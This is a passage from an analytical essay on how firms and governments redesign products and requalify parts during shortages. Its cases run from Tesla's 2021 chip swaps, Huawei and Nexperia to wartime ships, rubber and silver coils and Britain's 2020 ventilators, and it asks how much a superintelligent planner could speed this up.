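Some of these steps can overlap, because programmers can start writing firmware on a demonstration board from the chipmaker. Suppose, with invented figures, that new boards take six weeks, firmware five and vehicle tests four. Done one after another, these steps take 15 weeks, and a planner that writes firmware instantly would cut this to ten. But a company that writes the firmware while it waits for the boards already needs only ten weeks, so instant firmware would not save it any time.

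### Tesla in 2021

Tesla's *Q1 2021 Update* (2021), a letter to shareholders, credits the company's record deliveries partly to a very fast switch to new microcontrollers, with firmware for chips from new suppliers. Tesla's *Q2 2021 Update* (2021) reported that its engineers were designing, developing and validating 19 new controller variants because of the shortage. According to Rev's *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q2 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), chief executive Elon Musk told investors in July 2021 that Tesla had substituted alternative chips and written the firmware "in a matter of weeks". He listed the steps as finding the chips, writing the firmware, integrating them with the vehicle, and testing.

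It isn't clear that any controller went through all of those steps in weeks. Musk's figure seems to refer to the firmware, and Tesla was still working on the 19 variants when it wrote its letter. The trade news site Utility Dive pointed out that Tesla also didn't disclose how many alternative chips it had used.

Tesla's production figures are better evidence. It built 206,421 cars in the second quarter, a record. Of these, 204,081 were Model 3s and Model Ys, about 86 percent of its installed capacity for those models, which was at least 950,000 a year, or 237,500 a quarter. Tesla cautions that installed capacity isn't the same as an achievable rate, so chips can't account for the whole gap. By this rough measure, the shortage reduced Tesla's potential output of these models by perhaps a seventh, and probably less. That is much smaller than the 53 percent fall at Japanese-owned subsidiaries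 after the 2011 earthquake, though nobody knows what share of its normal chip supply Tesla was missing.

The shortage still limited Tesla's growth. On the same July call, Musk said that the slowest parts in the supply chain would determine growth for the rest of the year, and that chip supply governed how many cars Tesla could build. His example was the module that controls the airbags and seatbelts. Tesla couldn't ship a car without one, and a lack of them severely limited production in Shanghai and California. He added that 17 different car models wouldn't have helped, because all would have needed the module.

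This is a pure case of weakest-link production. Tesla couldn't build one extra car on a day when the airbag modules ran out, however well its engineers had done with the other controllers. Musk didn't explain why the module was so hard to get, but it is a part that no carmaker can leave out or test carelessly.

Tesla removed one of the two electronic control units from the steering racks of cars built in Shanghai, according to a CNBC report cited by Teslarati, a news site that covers the company. Engineers considered the second unit a redundant backup, and internal memos described it as necessary only for Level 3 automation, at which a car drives itself under some conditions without constant supervision. Tesla shipped thousands of cars without the unit and did not tell the buyers. Removing it took far less work than replacing it would have, but it left those cars without a backup and perhaps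 unable to be upgraded to Level 3 later.

Tesla also began removing radar sensors in 2021. It said driving data from more than a million cars had allowed it to rely on cameras instead, so the removal is poor evidence of redesign in response to a shortage.

By 2022, Tesla was going further by using fewer chips. In another report, Utility Dive describes how engineers rewrote software so that one chip could do two jobs, and quotes Musk's admission that "we had more chips than we needed". Andrew Baglino, a senior engineer at Tesla, pointed out that fewer chips also meant fewer things that could fail. In Kremer's model, removing a chip removes one of the qualities that are multiplied together. But Tesla was still buying about 1,600 different silicon parts from 43 companies.

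Tesla achieved some of its record car production by moving scarce parts to the products where they were worth most. It gave cars priority over the Powerwall, its home battery, and for a time sold Powerwalls only to customers who also bought its solar panels. But Tesla told shareholders that further workarounds might be difficult to sustain, and the *TSLA Q3 2021 Quarterly Update* (2021) still listed chip shortages among the reasons Tesla's factories couldn't run at full speed.

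### Carmakers that didn't own their code

The usual explanation for Tesla's success is that it writes its own software. Morris (2022), in *Tesla Vs Chip Shortage*, cites New York Times reporting that suppliers controlled both the computer hardware and the software in other companies' cars, so those carmakers could not rewrite the code themselves. Many also let suppliers negotiate with the chipmakers, which left them with little bargaining power when chips ran short. Morris was writing for a company that sells Tesla accessories, but he quotes Wharton professor Morris Cohen, who gives the same explanation.

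Owning the code probably explains much of Tesla's speed. A carmaker that wants a different chip in a supplier's controller has to persuade the supplier, which has other customers and its own engineers to schedule. But this explanation is incomplete, because suppliers employ programmers too, and they lose sales when they can't deliver. They also had plenty of time. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that chip shortages reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022, and 524,000 in the first half of 2023. S&P compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimates of their planned production, so the totals depend on those estimates. But if a few weeks of programming had been the only obstacle, the losses probably wouldn't have continued for more than two years.

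Tesla also had an easier job than most carmakers because the Model 3 and Model Y made up 99 percent of its output in the second quarter of 2021, so one new controller could serve nearly every car it built. A company with dozens of models would need to test a new chip in many more combinations. Comparing Tesla's growth with other carmakers' losses also exaggerates the benefit of redesign, since Tesla was adding production lines and would have grown quickly anyway.

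Stocks of chips helped carmakers for a while. Teslarati reports that Tesla held a buffer, which would have given its engineers time to finish a replacement before production stopped. According to The Japan Times (2021), other carmakers had stocks too, but by September 2021 they were using them up, and other industries had no more chips to spare.

Hearsch's remark suggests there was a limit to how far the rest of the industry could have copied Tesla. Cohen describes Tesla as replacing chips in short supply with chips that were not. AlixPartners forecast a loss of 7.7 million vehicles, or about 1.9 million a quarter, which is more than nine times Tesla's entire production in the second quarter. If every carmaker had switched to the same alternatives as quickly as Tesla, those chips would probably have run short too. A planner directing a whole industrial explosion would be in the industry's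 position rather than Tesla's.

None of these accounts separates the effects of software, chip inventories, bargaining power and a simple model range. At most, they suggest that a company with its own software can switch to substitute chips faster than its rivals, as long as enough substitutes are still for sale.

Carmakers have since tried to make chips easier to substitute before another shortage. According to Morris, Mercedes planned to write its own software and use more standardised chips in its new models, instead of what one board member called "one thousand different chips". In the CES formula, this raises σ, the elasticity of substitution.

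### Huawei's 13,000 parts

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, had a harder problem than the carmakers, because it couldn't expect its old suppliers to come back. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. Successive controls cut it off from American companies' chips and from the American technology it used to design its own chips and have partners manufacture them.

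In a speech in China in February 2023, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had responded by developing more than 13,000 alternative components and more than 4,000 replacement circuit boards within three years. *What Huawei's CEO Thinks of America* (Zhang, 2023) translates extracts from the speech.

These figures come only from Ren, and Reuters could not verify them (Malay Mail, 2023). He didn't specify the parts or what share of Huawei's supply they made up (Taipei Times, 2023). A resistor and a processor would each count as one component. If the numbers are right, Huawei finished about 12 components and nearly four boards a day for three years.

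Such a pace is possible only if engineers work on thousands of replacements at once, which should suit a planner that can run many copies of itself. The whole programme took three years, but replacing many of the individual parts may have taken months. New boards are of little use without the parts that go on them, though, and Ren also said that production of the boards had only just become stable because Huawei had only just obtained a domestic supply of components.

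The programme was expensive. Huawei spent $23.8 billion on research and development in 2022, though not all of it on replacements. The programme also drew on nearly 20 years of earlier work in basic science, according to Ren. Tech Wire Asia's *What three years of US sanctions did to Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, put the sanctions' damage to its phone business at $30 billion or more a year.

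The success Ren reported did not extend to the most advanced chips. In answer to questions after the speech, he said that these were still difficult to make in China and that the country would need other ways to catch up, according to Jiji Press' *中国・華為、1万3000点の部品調達を国内シフト 米の取引制限受け* (2023).

The main obstacle is lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. They can still print fine patterns by splitting each pattern into several exposures, but each extra exposure adds a chance of misalignment or a defect. If each exposure left 98 percent of the chips usable, a layer that needed four exposures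 would leave about 92 percent, and the losses would compound across the many layers of an advanced chip.

Huawei has sold phones with chips made this way. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describe the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that it performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

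Lacking the machine left Huawei about three years behind in performance. This supports the optimists, since going without one of the most specialised machines in the world did not stop production of a complex product. It also bears on the question Binder's readers raised about robots, because many robots could probably work with chips that are three years out of date. But Huawei could fall back on DUV only because China already had DUV machines, which ASML also makes. China has reportedly started mass-producing its own DUV machines. An analyst told Kwang and Lee that the challenge was now to manufacture these machines reliably and get enough working chips out of them.

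Huawei is also trying redesign. Its LogicFolding method stacks layers of circuits, which shortens the wiring and fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing. *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* (Jacobs) reports that the company is aiming for a density comparable to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. However, stacked circuits trap heat, and people familiar with the work told reporters that results had become more stable only in the past year. Huawei has published no independent comparison with its competitors' chips.

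In October 2026, Huawei launched a phone series with processors designed under the same programme, but one of its executives, Richard Yu, said that EUV machines were still essential for advanced chips (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026). Seven years after the blacklisting, redesign had reduced the disadvantage of lacking EUV but not removed it.

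### Simple chips from Nexperia

In October 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple components such as transistors, left carmakers needing to replace chips that run no code. They should have had little trouble if firmware were the main obstacle to replacing chips.

Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government intervened to stop it from moving operations to China. Beijing retaliated by banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, China, and carmakers soon ran short. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

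The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the shortage eased when the two governments reversed their measures. Beijing allowed exports for civilian use again in November. As after the Japanese earthquake, the original chips became available again within months, so the episode shows little about how far carmakers could have replaced them with substitutes.

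Some obstacles to using other suppliers were political. CNews' *Китай наносит ответный удар. Заморожены активы мятежного производителя микросхем Nexperia* (2026) reports that the risk of shortages persisted even after exports resumed, and that the European Union considered temporarily lifting new sanctions on another Chinese chipmaker, Yangjie. A planner in charge of the whole world's industry would not face such bans. But in the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China build rival economies, and each would have good reason to cut off the other's supply of parts.

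Nexperia's own factories offer a longer test. The Dutch side of the company stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese side, which Wingtech complained about in its half-year results (Global Times, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). The Chinese side began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and Yicai Global reported in September 2026 that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* described the Chinese side as qualifying Chinese wafer suppliers and producing chips on 12-inch wafers.

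Replacing the wafers for some of the simplest chips in a car took most of a year, even though no firmware had to be written. Testing caused only part of the delay. The two halves of Nexperia were also fighting over payments and control, and new suppliers had to find capacity. The legal dispute could last longer than the technical work, because Nexperia and Wingtech are suing each other and a Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.

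### What faster programming would change

Firmware was a large part of Tesla's work in 2021, and AI can now do much of this kind of programming. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) is evidence that AI has made it faster to port code, which means translating it for a different language or machine. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and originally wrote it in a language called Zig.

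Programs like Bun run on ordinary computers, so programmers can try a new version within seconds and run thousands of automatic tests without building any hardware. An airbag controller's firmware, by contrast, has to determine within a few hundredths of a second whether the car has crashed, using signals from real sensors through a particular chip's peripherals. A perfect translation of the code may still fail because the new chip restarts when the battery voltage dips, or because the new board picks up interference from a nearby motor. Engineers can find such faults only by testing on the new hardware or a good model of it. Faster porting also doesn't give a carmaker the right to use its supplier's code.

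A planner could still shorten the tests. Engineers already connect real controllers to computers that simulate the rest of the car, which lets them try many faults without driving. With better simulators, they would catch more mistakes before the first road test. The boards would not arrive any sooner, though, and for a safety-related part, engineers would have to show that the simulator's results match those from real cars.

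AI programming may help most before a shortage begins. In 2021, keeping firmware ready for several alternative chips in every controller would have taken a lot of skilled work. If AI does that work, a company can port the code, build the boards and finish the vehicle tests in advance, then switch as soon as one chip runs out.

Approving more sources for each part could help a great deal, because a shortage of any one of many parts can hold up a car. Tesla, for example, buys 1,600 different silicon parts. If each source has an independent 1 percent chance of running short in a given year, the chance of getting through the year without a shortage of any part is about one in ten million with one source per part, 85 percent with two, and 99.8 percent with three.

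The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that chips run short independently of each other. In 2021, many kinds ran short at the same time. A carmaker with tested firmware for three chips still can't build the car if all three have sold out. It then needs more chip factories, and Musk estimated that building one would take Tesla 12 to 18 months, "even moving like lightning".

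## Redesigning whole products in war and emergency

A government at war can commandeer an industry's chips or order someone to build a chip factory, which no carmaker could do in 2021. The wartime factories that *AI 2027* takes as its model are therefore the nearest precedent for a build-up under one planner. In the Second World War, the United States ran short of gears, engines, copper and rubber almost immediately, and its engineers redesigned products to work around all four shortages.

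### Ships without gears

A steam turbine spins too fast to drive a propeller directly, so a turbine ship needs reduction gears, large and precisely cut wheels that slow the rotation. Turbines and gears were both scarce, and warships had priority. The Liberty ship, the standard American cargo ship of the war, instead used the older triple-expansion engine. In this engine, steam pushes three pistons in turn, and the pistons drive the shaft without gears.

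The first Liberty ship took almost eight months to build. *Liberty Ship or Victory Ship?* describes its engine as an obsolete nineteenth-century type that produced 2,500 horsepower and gave the ship a top speed of 11 knots. British yards had kept fitting such engines to cargo ships between the wars, so nobody had to invent a new one. According to Maritime Reporter (2014), one Californian ironworks, Hendy, made 754 of the engines in three and a half years, or one every 40.8 hours, enough for about a third of all Liberty ships.

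The loss of speed was tolerable. A crossing of 3,000 nautical miles takes 11.4 days at 11 knots and 8.3 days at 15, roughly the speed of the turbine-driven Victory ships that followed. If both ships also spend 11.4 days in port per crossing, the slower one carries about 13 percent less cargo a year. The slower ship was also easier for submarines to catch. Turbines remained scarce, and the first Victory ship wasn't ready until February 1944.

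The US Navy had less speed to spare in its destroyer escorts, small warships that protected convoys from submarines. *Navy-After-Next Contingency Producible Corvette* (McCarton and Garzke, 2004), a historical study for the navy, describes how shortages split the programme into six classes with different engines. In late 1941, the navy chose diesel engines with electric drive for the first class because reduction gears were a bottleneck. Diesels then ran short too, because submarines and landing craft needed the same engines, according to the Destroyer History Foundation. The navy responded by putting four diesels instead of eight in each of the 254 ships in three classes.

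Halving the number of engines lowered the design speed of the first class from 24 knots to 19. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so half the engines still give about four fifths of the speed. The navy got twice as many ships from the same supply of diesels. It couldn't have kept cutting engines for long, because by the same rule a ship with one engine instead of eight would reach only 12 knots, which is slower than a submarine on the surface.

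The navy wanted to regain the lost speed in other classes, so in January 1942 it asked General Electric to develop a turbo-electric plant, in which a steam turbine generates electricity for a motor without gears. Ships with this plant reached 24 knots, but they needed a hull 17 feet longer, cost more to build and run, and had about half the range of the comparable diesel ships.

President Roosevelt authorised the destroyer escorts in August 1941. Only two were in service by the end of January 1943, but more than 300 were a year later. McCarton and Garzke blame most of the early delay on landing craft, which had priority for much of 1942 and used many of the same mechanical components. Engineers had found ways around the bottlenecks in gears and then in diesel engines, but the ships still had to wait for these shared components.

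### Silver from the Treasury

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated uranium for the first atomic bombs with huge electromagnets, whose coils would normally have taken thousands of tons of copper. Defense projects needed more copper than the national supply could provide, according to the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025). The army borrowed silver from the US Treasury and used it for the coils instead.

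Silver conducts slightly better than copper but is denser, so about 11 tons of silver replace 10 tons of copper. Silver was close to a drop-in replacement, with no loss of performance, but using it still took a large manufacturing effort. The physicist Cameron Reed reports in *Bullion to B-fields* that contractors melted and cast more than 14,000 tons between October 1942 and September 1944. The Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts the loan at 14,700 tons, worth $600 million, and says all but 67 tons were returned after the war.

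That works out at about $20 a pound, and no ordinary manufacturer would wind a coil with silver at that price. The army could do it because the metal was sitting unused in government vaults and because it was only borrowing. Its advantage was access to the Treasury, since any physicist could have thought of silver. A planner with authority over every stock of material would have the same advantage more widely. However, the silver could free its roughly 13,000 tons of copper only once, and an economy that doubles every year would soon use up its idle stocks.

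### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber. Field, in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, calls rubber the one strategic material with effectively no domestic source. At the end of 1941 the country had about 500,000 long tons in stock, less than a year's supply.

Chemists already knew what to replace it with. *The Synthetic Rubber Program*, a Library of Congress history, notes that the ability to make synthetic rubber had existed for over two decades. The government chose Buna-S, which it called GR-S, a rubber made from butadiene and styrene. Industry and government settled on a common recipe on 26 March 1942, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives the yearly output, which can be compared with wartime needs of about 700,000 long tons a year:

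| Year | GR-S produced (long tons) | Share of yearly need |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 0.5% |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 26% |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 96% |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 108% |

So even in a crash programme, it took about two years to get from an agreed recipe to a supply that roughly met the need. In a scenario where output would otherwise double every year, it would double twice in that time. Companies shared their patents, and the government took control of around 51 plants, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

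Until the plants were running, the country mostly got by on its rubber stockpile and on using less. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, under the financier Bernard Baruch, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour and an average cap on driving of 5,000 miles per car a year. It also called for nationwide petrol rationing, because motorists with less petrol would wear out fewer tyres.

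Time reported in 1942 that some Buna-S truck tyres had lasted over 50,000 miles, and that the material wore better than natural rubber in some tests. But GR-S heats up more than natural rubber as it flexes, so tyres for heavy trucks and aircraft still needed some natural rubber. Field argues that the rubber shortage reduced both manufacturing productivity and the country's military capability. The rubber programme succeeded only after the worst of the shortage had done its damage.

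### Ball bearings after Schweinfurt

In August and October 1943, American bombers attacked the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt to create a bottleneck in Germany's supply of ball bearings, which tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft all needed. The town's five ball-bearing factories made about half of that supply, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers, dismissed bottleneck objectives of this kind as "panacea targets" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*).

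The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) reported that Schweinfurt's output had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level by September 1943, but found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who worked on the Survey, recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that the raids caused the Germans no lasting difficulty.

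Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, described a much narrower escape in his memoirs. He wrote that the first raid cost Germany 38 percent of its bearings and the second 67 percent. He believed arms production would have stopped within four months if the Allies had kept attacking all the bearing plants.

The two accounts can be reconciled. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and lost 65 percent of its output, the national loss was about a third, close to Speer's figure for the first raid. The Survey recorded what happened when the Americans, after heavy losses, stopped bombing Schweinfurt for four months, while Speer was guessing what would have happened if they had continued. He had an interest in making his crisis management look heroic, but the Survey's finding doesn't show that his guess was wrong.

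Redesign was one of several ways Germany coped. Engineers replaced ball bearings wherever they could with plain bearings, in which the shaft turns inside an oiled sleeve. Plain bearings usually have more friction and more lubrication problems. Manufacturers also drew on stocks, which Speer says lasted six to eight weeks, and bought bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. The bombs had damaged buildings more than machine tools, so managers could repair the machines and spread them over many sites. In Outlook India, Galbraith credits relocated machinery and more determined management, and doesn't mention redesign.

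Bearing production took about a year to recover, but stocks ran out in two months, so the other measures must have mattered. The sources don't give separate figures for imports, dispersal and redesign. Schweinfurt doesn't prove that designers can do without a critical part, because Germany only had fewer bearings for a while and then got most of its capacity back.

### Ventilators from old designs

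Britain's ventilator programme of 2020 is a better comparison of new and existing designs, because the government paid for both at the same time. At the start of March, health officials thought England might need up to 90,000 beds with mechanical ventilators. Hospitals reported having about 7,400. On 13 March, the Cabinet Office began recruiting manufacturers and designers.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) lists 17 projects that received support. By its labels, nine were new designs and eight were existing products or developments of them. The Cabinet Office eventually ordered these:

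| Device | Origin | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Penlon ESO2 | Simplified version of an anaesthesia machine | about 11,700 |
| Breas Nippy 4+ and Vivo 65 | Recently launched products | 2,000 |
| Smiths Parapac variants | Existing transport ventilator | about 1,500 |
| All new designs | From scratch | 0 |

One new design did succeed outside this programme, a simpler breathing aid from University College London. The Cabinet Office passed it to the health department, which ordered 10,000. It helps patients who can still breathe on their own, so it couldn't replace a mechanical ventilator.

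Officials ordered whichever devices passed the regulator's tests first, which favoured designs that had already passed most of them. Approval normally takes 18 to 24 months. Draeger, an established manufacturer, told the auditors that a ventilator with several modes usually takes five to seven years from concept to market. The specification also kept changing. The first version, on 14 March, was very basic, but by 10 April doctors had learned more about the disease and wanted machines that could clear patients' lungs and help wean them off ventilation. Professor Derek Hill told the Science Media Centre (2020) that the teams behind the novel designs were very talented but inexperienced in ventilators.

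The zero in the table somewhat understates what the newcomers could have achieved. The Cabinet Office believed that five more products, including three designed from scratch, could have passed with more time, but it stopped funding them because demand had fallen. It spent £113 million on designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators it didn't buy. That spending seems sensible as insurance, given what officials feared in March.

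Penlon normally made 40 to 50 machines a month. With Ford, Airbus, McLaren and others making sub-assemblies, it delivered about 11,700 in twelve weeks, roughly 90 times its usual rate. Each machine had 582 different components, and the consortium's main difficulty was getting enough of them. It identified the likely bottlenecks early and ordered in bulk, with a government promise to pay for parts for up to 30,000 machines.

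Even so, it would have been too late for the emergency officials had planned for. The first Penlon machines left the factory on 13 April, a day before the first peak of hospital admissions. By then, the Cabinet Office's programme had produced only about 200 ventilators of all kinds. Hospitals coped because far fewer patients needed ventilation than the worst case assumed. According to Wired-Gov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* (2020), a parliamentary committee praised the effort but criticised the lack of any plan for buying extra critical care equipment.

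### Forced substitution

The health department also spent about £2.2 million on 750 transport ventilators from abroad that doctors weren't comfortable using in intensive care. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "forced substitution" for purchases like this, in which a buyer who can't get the right product takes one that is worse, more expensive or less suitable because it is available.

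Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, traced shortages of housing, materials, labour and consumer goods in the Soviet bloc's planned economies to common causes, and argued that the economic system permanently reproduced them. A capitalist firm usually stops expanding when it runs out of customers, but a socialist firm had a plan to fulfil and a state that covered its losses, so it kept expanding until it ran out of some physical input. Managers then routinely substituted whatever they could find. For example, a machine plant that couldn't get the right grade of steel might use a heavier one, and its machines still counted towards the plan.

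An observer who counted only the machines such a plant made would conclude that σ was quite high, because the loss would appear only later, when the machines wore out early or used too much fuel. In Kremer's terms, the plant had made up for a missing quantity with a lower quality, which then affected the products that customers built around those machines.

A fast industrial build-up would resemble Kornai's economy in one respect, since there would always be a use for more robots and each factory would expand until some input ran short. Forced substitution would be normal. A superintelligent planner should handle it much better than Soviet managers did, because it could measure quality instead of counting units and would have no reason to hide a bad substitute from itself. But it couldn't prevent one substitution from causing the next shortage, as happened when the US Navy turned from gears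 to diesels.

### Waiting for drawings or for factories

Engineering work sometimes held up these programmes. Construction of the magnet plant at Oak Ridge began in February 1943, and the designers soon couldn't produce blueprints fast enough for the builders, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A superintelligent planner would have removed that delay. It would have helped less with the shortage of workers skilled enough to build to the specifications, though instructions through a headset might have enabled some less skilled workers to do so.

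For rubber, we can roughly estimate how the time was divided. At Institute, West Virginia, which became the largest government rubber plant, workers started building the units that make the rubber itself in August 1942. The units began operating seven months later, and the first shipment left on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men worked there in 12-hour shifts, around the clock, seven days a week.

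That first shipment came almost 16 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Construction took about seven of those months. Most of the other nine were spent choosing the recipe, the process, and the size and location of the plants, doing design work, and ordering equipment. A planner that made every decision and finished every drawing on the first day might have cut the wait by about half. To cut it further, the planner would have had to build faster than 7,000 men could, or start before the war. Businesses and officials had known for years that Japan might cut off the rubber supply, yet the first government contracts for synthetic rubber plants, in May 1941, covered only 40,000 tons a year.

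Poor foresight also delayed the warships. In September 1942, Vice Admiral Robinson, the navy's head of procurement, wrote that component factories had held up shipbuilding much more than slipways had. McCarton and Garzke quote his explanation that a factory for making machines is usually harder to build than a slipway, and that nobody had realised in time how many components the ships would need. Better planning could have fixed the forecast, which is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the factories still had to be built. When turbo-electric machinery ran short, builders started a huge new plant in a cornfield in May 1942, and it made its first deliveries by the end of the year.

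McCarton and Garzke conclude that component shortages generally didn't determine how long the ships took to build, because an enormous industrial expansion prevented lasting shortages. The navy spent $400 million on factories for motors, turbines, gears and similar parts. So the redesigns mostly helped temporarily, until new factories ended the shortages.

In Britain, the slowest step for the Penlon ventilator was regulatory approval, not design or construction. The regulator had to approve the device and then each new production site, and output rose in May as more sites passed. The regulator gave these approvals in weeks by granting authorisations for exceptional use, while the government accepted liability if the machines failed. Some of the time saved therefore came from accepting more risk, which a planner could do without being any better at engineering.

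### Programmes that went badly

Evidence drawn only from famous cases will make redesign look more reliable than it is. People retell stories like the Liberty ships and the Treasury silver because the substitutions worked, but they rarely mention the 48 minesweepers and 58 submarine chasers that the US Navy cancelled in April 1942 for lack of steel.

McCarton and Garzke partly remedy this by covering all 1,345 destroyers and emergency escorts that the United States built for the two world wars, including the disappointing programmes. Three programmes used simplified designs meant for rapid production. None brought its first ships into service much sooner than ordering more of the complicated destroyers that yards were already building would have, because the new designs needed time for drawings, new yards and training. The destroyer escorts' simpler design did help later. They took an average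 of seven months each to build, compared with 11.5 for destroyers of the same war, and arrived in large numbers once production had settled down.

The other two programmes never achieved rapid production. In the First World War, Ford agreed to mass-produce a simple submarine hunter, the Eagle boat, at a new plant on the River Rouge near Detroit. Ford had no experience of building warships and had to create the yard from nothing. It completed only 60 boats, at an average of 8.7 months each. Two decades later, the same company built the bombers at Willow Run that Alexander uses to argue for a fast robot build-up.

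The patrol frigates of the Second World War had a simple British design and were ready to launch an average of 2.6 months after work began, but fitting them out took another eight months. Yards on the coasts needed 7.4 months in total, while yards on the Great Lakes needed 14.4, partly because they lacked know-how. The lake yards aligned the engines cold, which damaged the bearings, whereas a Californian yard had aligned them hot from the start. A planner in charge of every yard would have told the lake yards this immediately. But the frigates built on the lakes also had to reach the sea down the Mississippi, where the channel was nine feet deep and the ships drew thirteen feet, so workers had to fasten four pontoons to each one.

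## How much of requalification is thinking and how much is waiting

British regulators approved Penlon's ventilators in weeks under emergency rules, while getting one metal approved for high-temperature nuclear reactors took 12 years. Whether a superintelligent planner could make the longer process nearly as short depends on how much of it is thinking and how much is waiting.

To requalify a changed part, engineers analyse how it might fail, make samples, test them, see how the part does with early users, and seek approval from a customer or regulator. A planner could finish the analysis and the paperwork almost immediately. Samples, tests and field experience require machines and calendar time, although a planner that understands the part better may need less of all three.

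### Six weeks for a chip, twelve years for an alloy

Chips for cars usually have to pass AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry group. According to ZVEI's *Handbook for Robustness Validation of Semiconductor Devices in Automotive Applications* (2015), the standard's major stress tests each require 77 chips from each of three production lots, 231 in all, with no failures. In one of these tests, the chips operate at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks, according to Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile*. A summary table from ASM International lists others of similar length, including 1,000 hours in hot, damp air. A laboratory with enough ovens can run most of them at the same time on separate samples.

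Making the samples can take longer than testing them. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a general standard for chips outside the harshest environments, requires samples made at the same site and by the same process that will supply customers. A planner therefore needs a working production line first, and can't substitute a few perfect chips built in a laboratory. A wafer can spend months on that line.

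JEDEC requires requalification after any change that could affect a chip's fit, function or reliability. onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2022) illustrates the kinds of changes chipmakers report to customers, such as a move to another wafer factory, a new wafer diameter, a new moulding compound, or a new base metal for the frame that holds the chip. A manufacturer coping with a shortage would make the same kinds of changes.

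American rules for the metal in an aircraft's structure require a level of proof rather than a number of hours of testing. If the failure of a single member would make a component lose its integrity, the designer must use a strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. If the designer assumes nothing about how strength varies, that takes 299 specimens, and the strength of the weakest becomes the design value. Pulling a specimen apart takes minutes. Fatigue tests take longer, but a machine that loads a specimen ten times a second completes ten million cycles in about 12 days. During that test, corrosion has only those 12 days to weaken the metal, compared with decades in service.

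Alloy 617, the nickel-based reactor metal, took far longer even though manufacturers already sold it for other uses. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets the code for which metals builders may use in a nuclear plant and how much stress each may carry. Idaho National Laboratory lists only five materials that the code already allowed for high-temperature reactors, four steels and one high-nickel alloy. Alloy 617 was the first new high-temperature material added to the code in 30 years, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *INL-led team completes 12-year quest to add alloy to ASME toolkit* (2020).

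Work continued after ASME's decision. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the new rules separately, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Effects of Notches on the Intermediate Creep-Rupture Life of Alloy 617 Weldment* describes further tests to answer the regulator's concerns. One concern was how long the metal lasts around notches, where stress concentrates.

A small budget probably explains much of the 12 years. Foro Nuclear's *A new material for high-temperature nuclear reactors* puts the programme's cost at $15 million, little more than a million a year. The slowest measurements are of creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under load. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial Alloy Qualified for New Use, Expanding Nuclear Operating* reports 21 creep frames, the machines that hold specimens under load. If a new alloy needed 200 creep tests of 10,000 hours each, they would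 take almost 11 years on 21 frames but about 14 months on 200.

More test frames can't shorten any single test, though. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the draft rules allowed Alloy 617 to serve for up to 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) at temperatures up to 954 °C. To avoid waiting that long for a measurement, engineers make the test harsher than normal use.

### Turning up the heat

Engineers call this an accelerated test. For chips they usually raise the temperature, because many of the reactions that wear a chip out go faster when it is hot. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one test hour represents:

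AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)·(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

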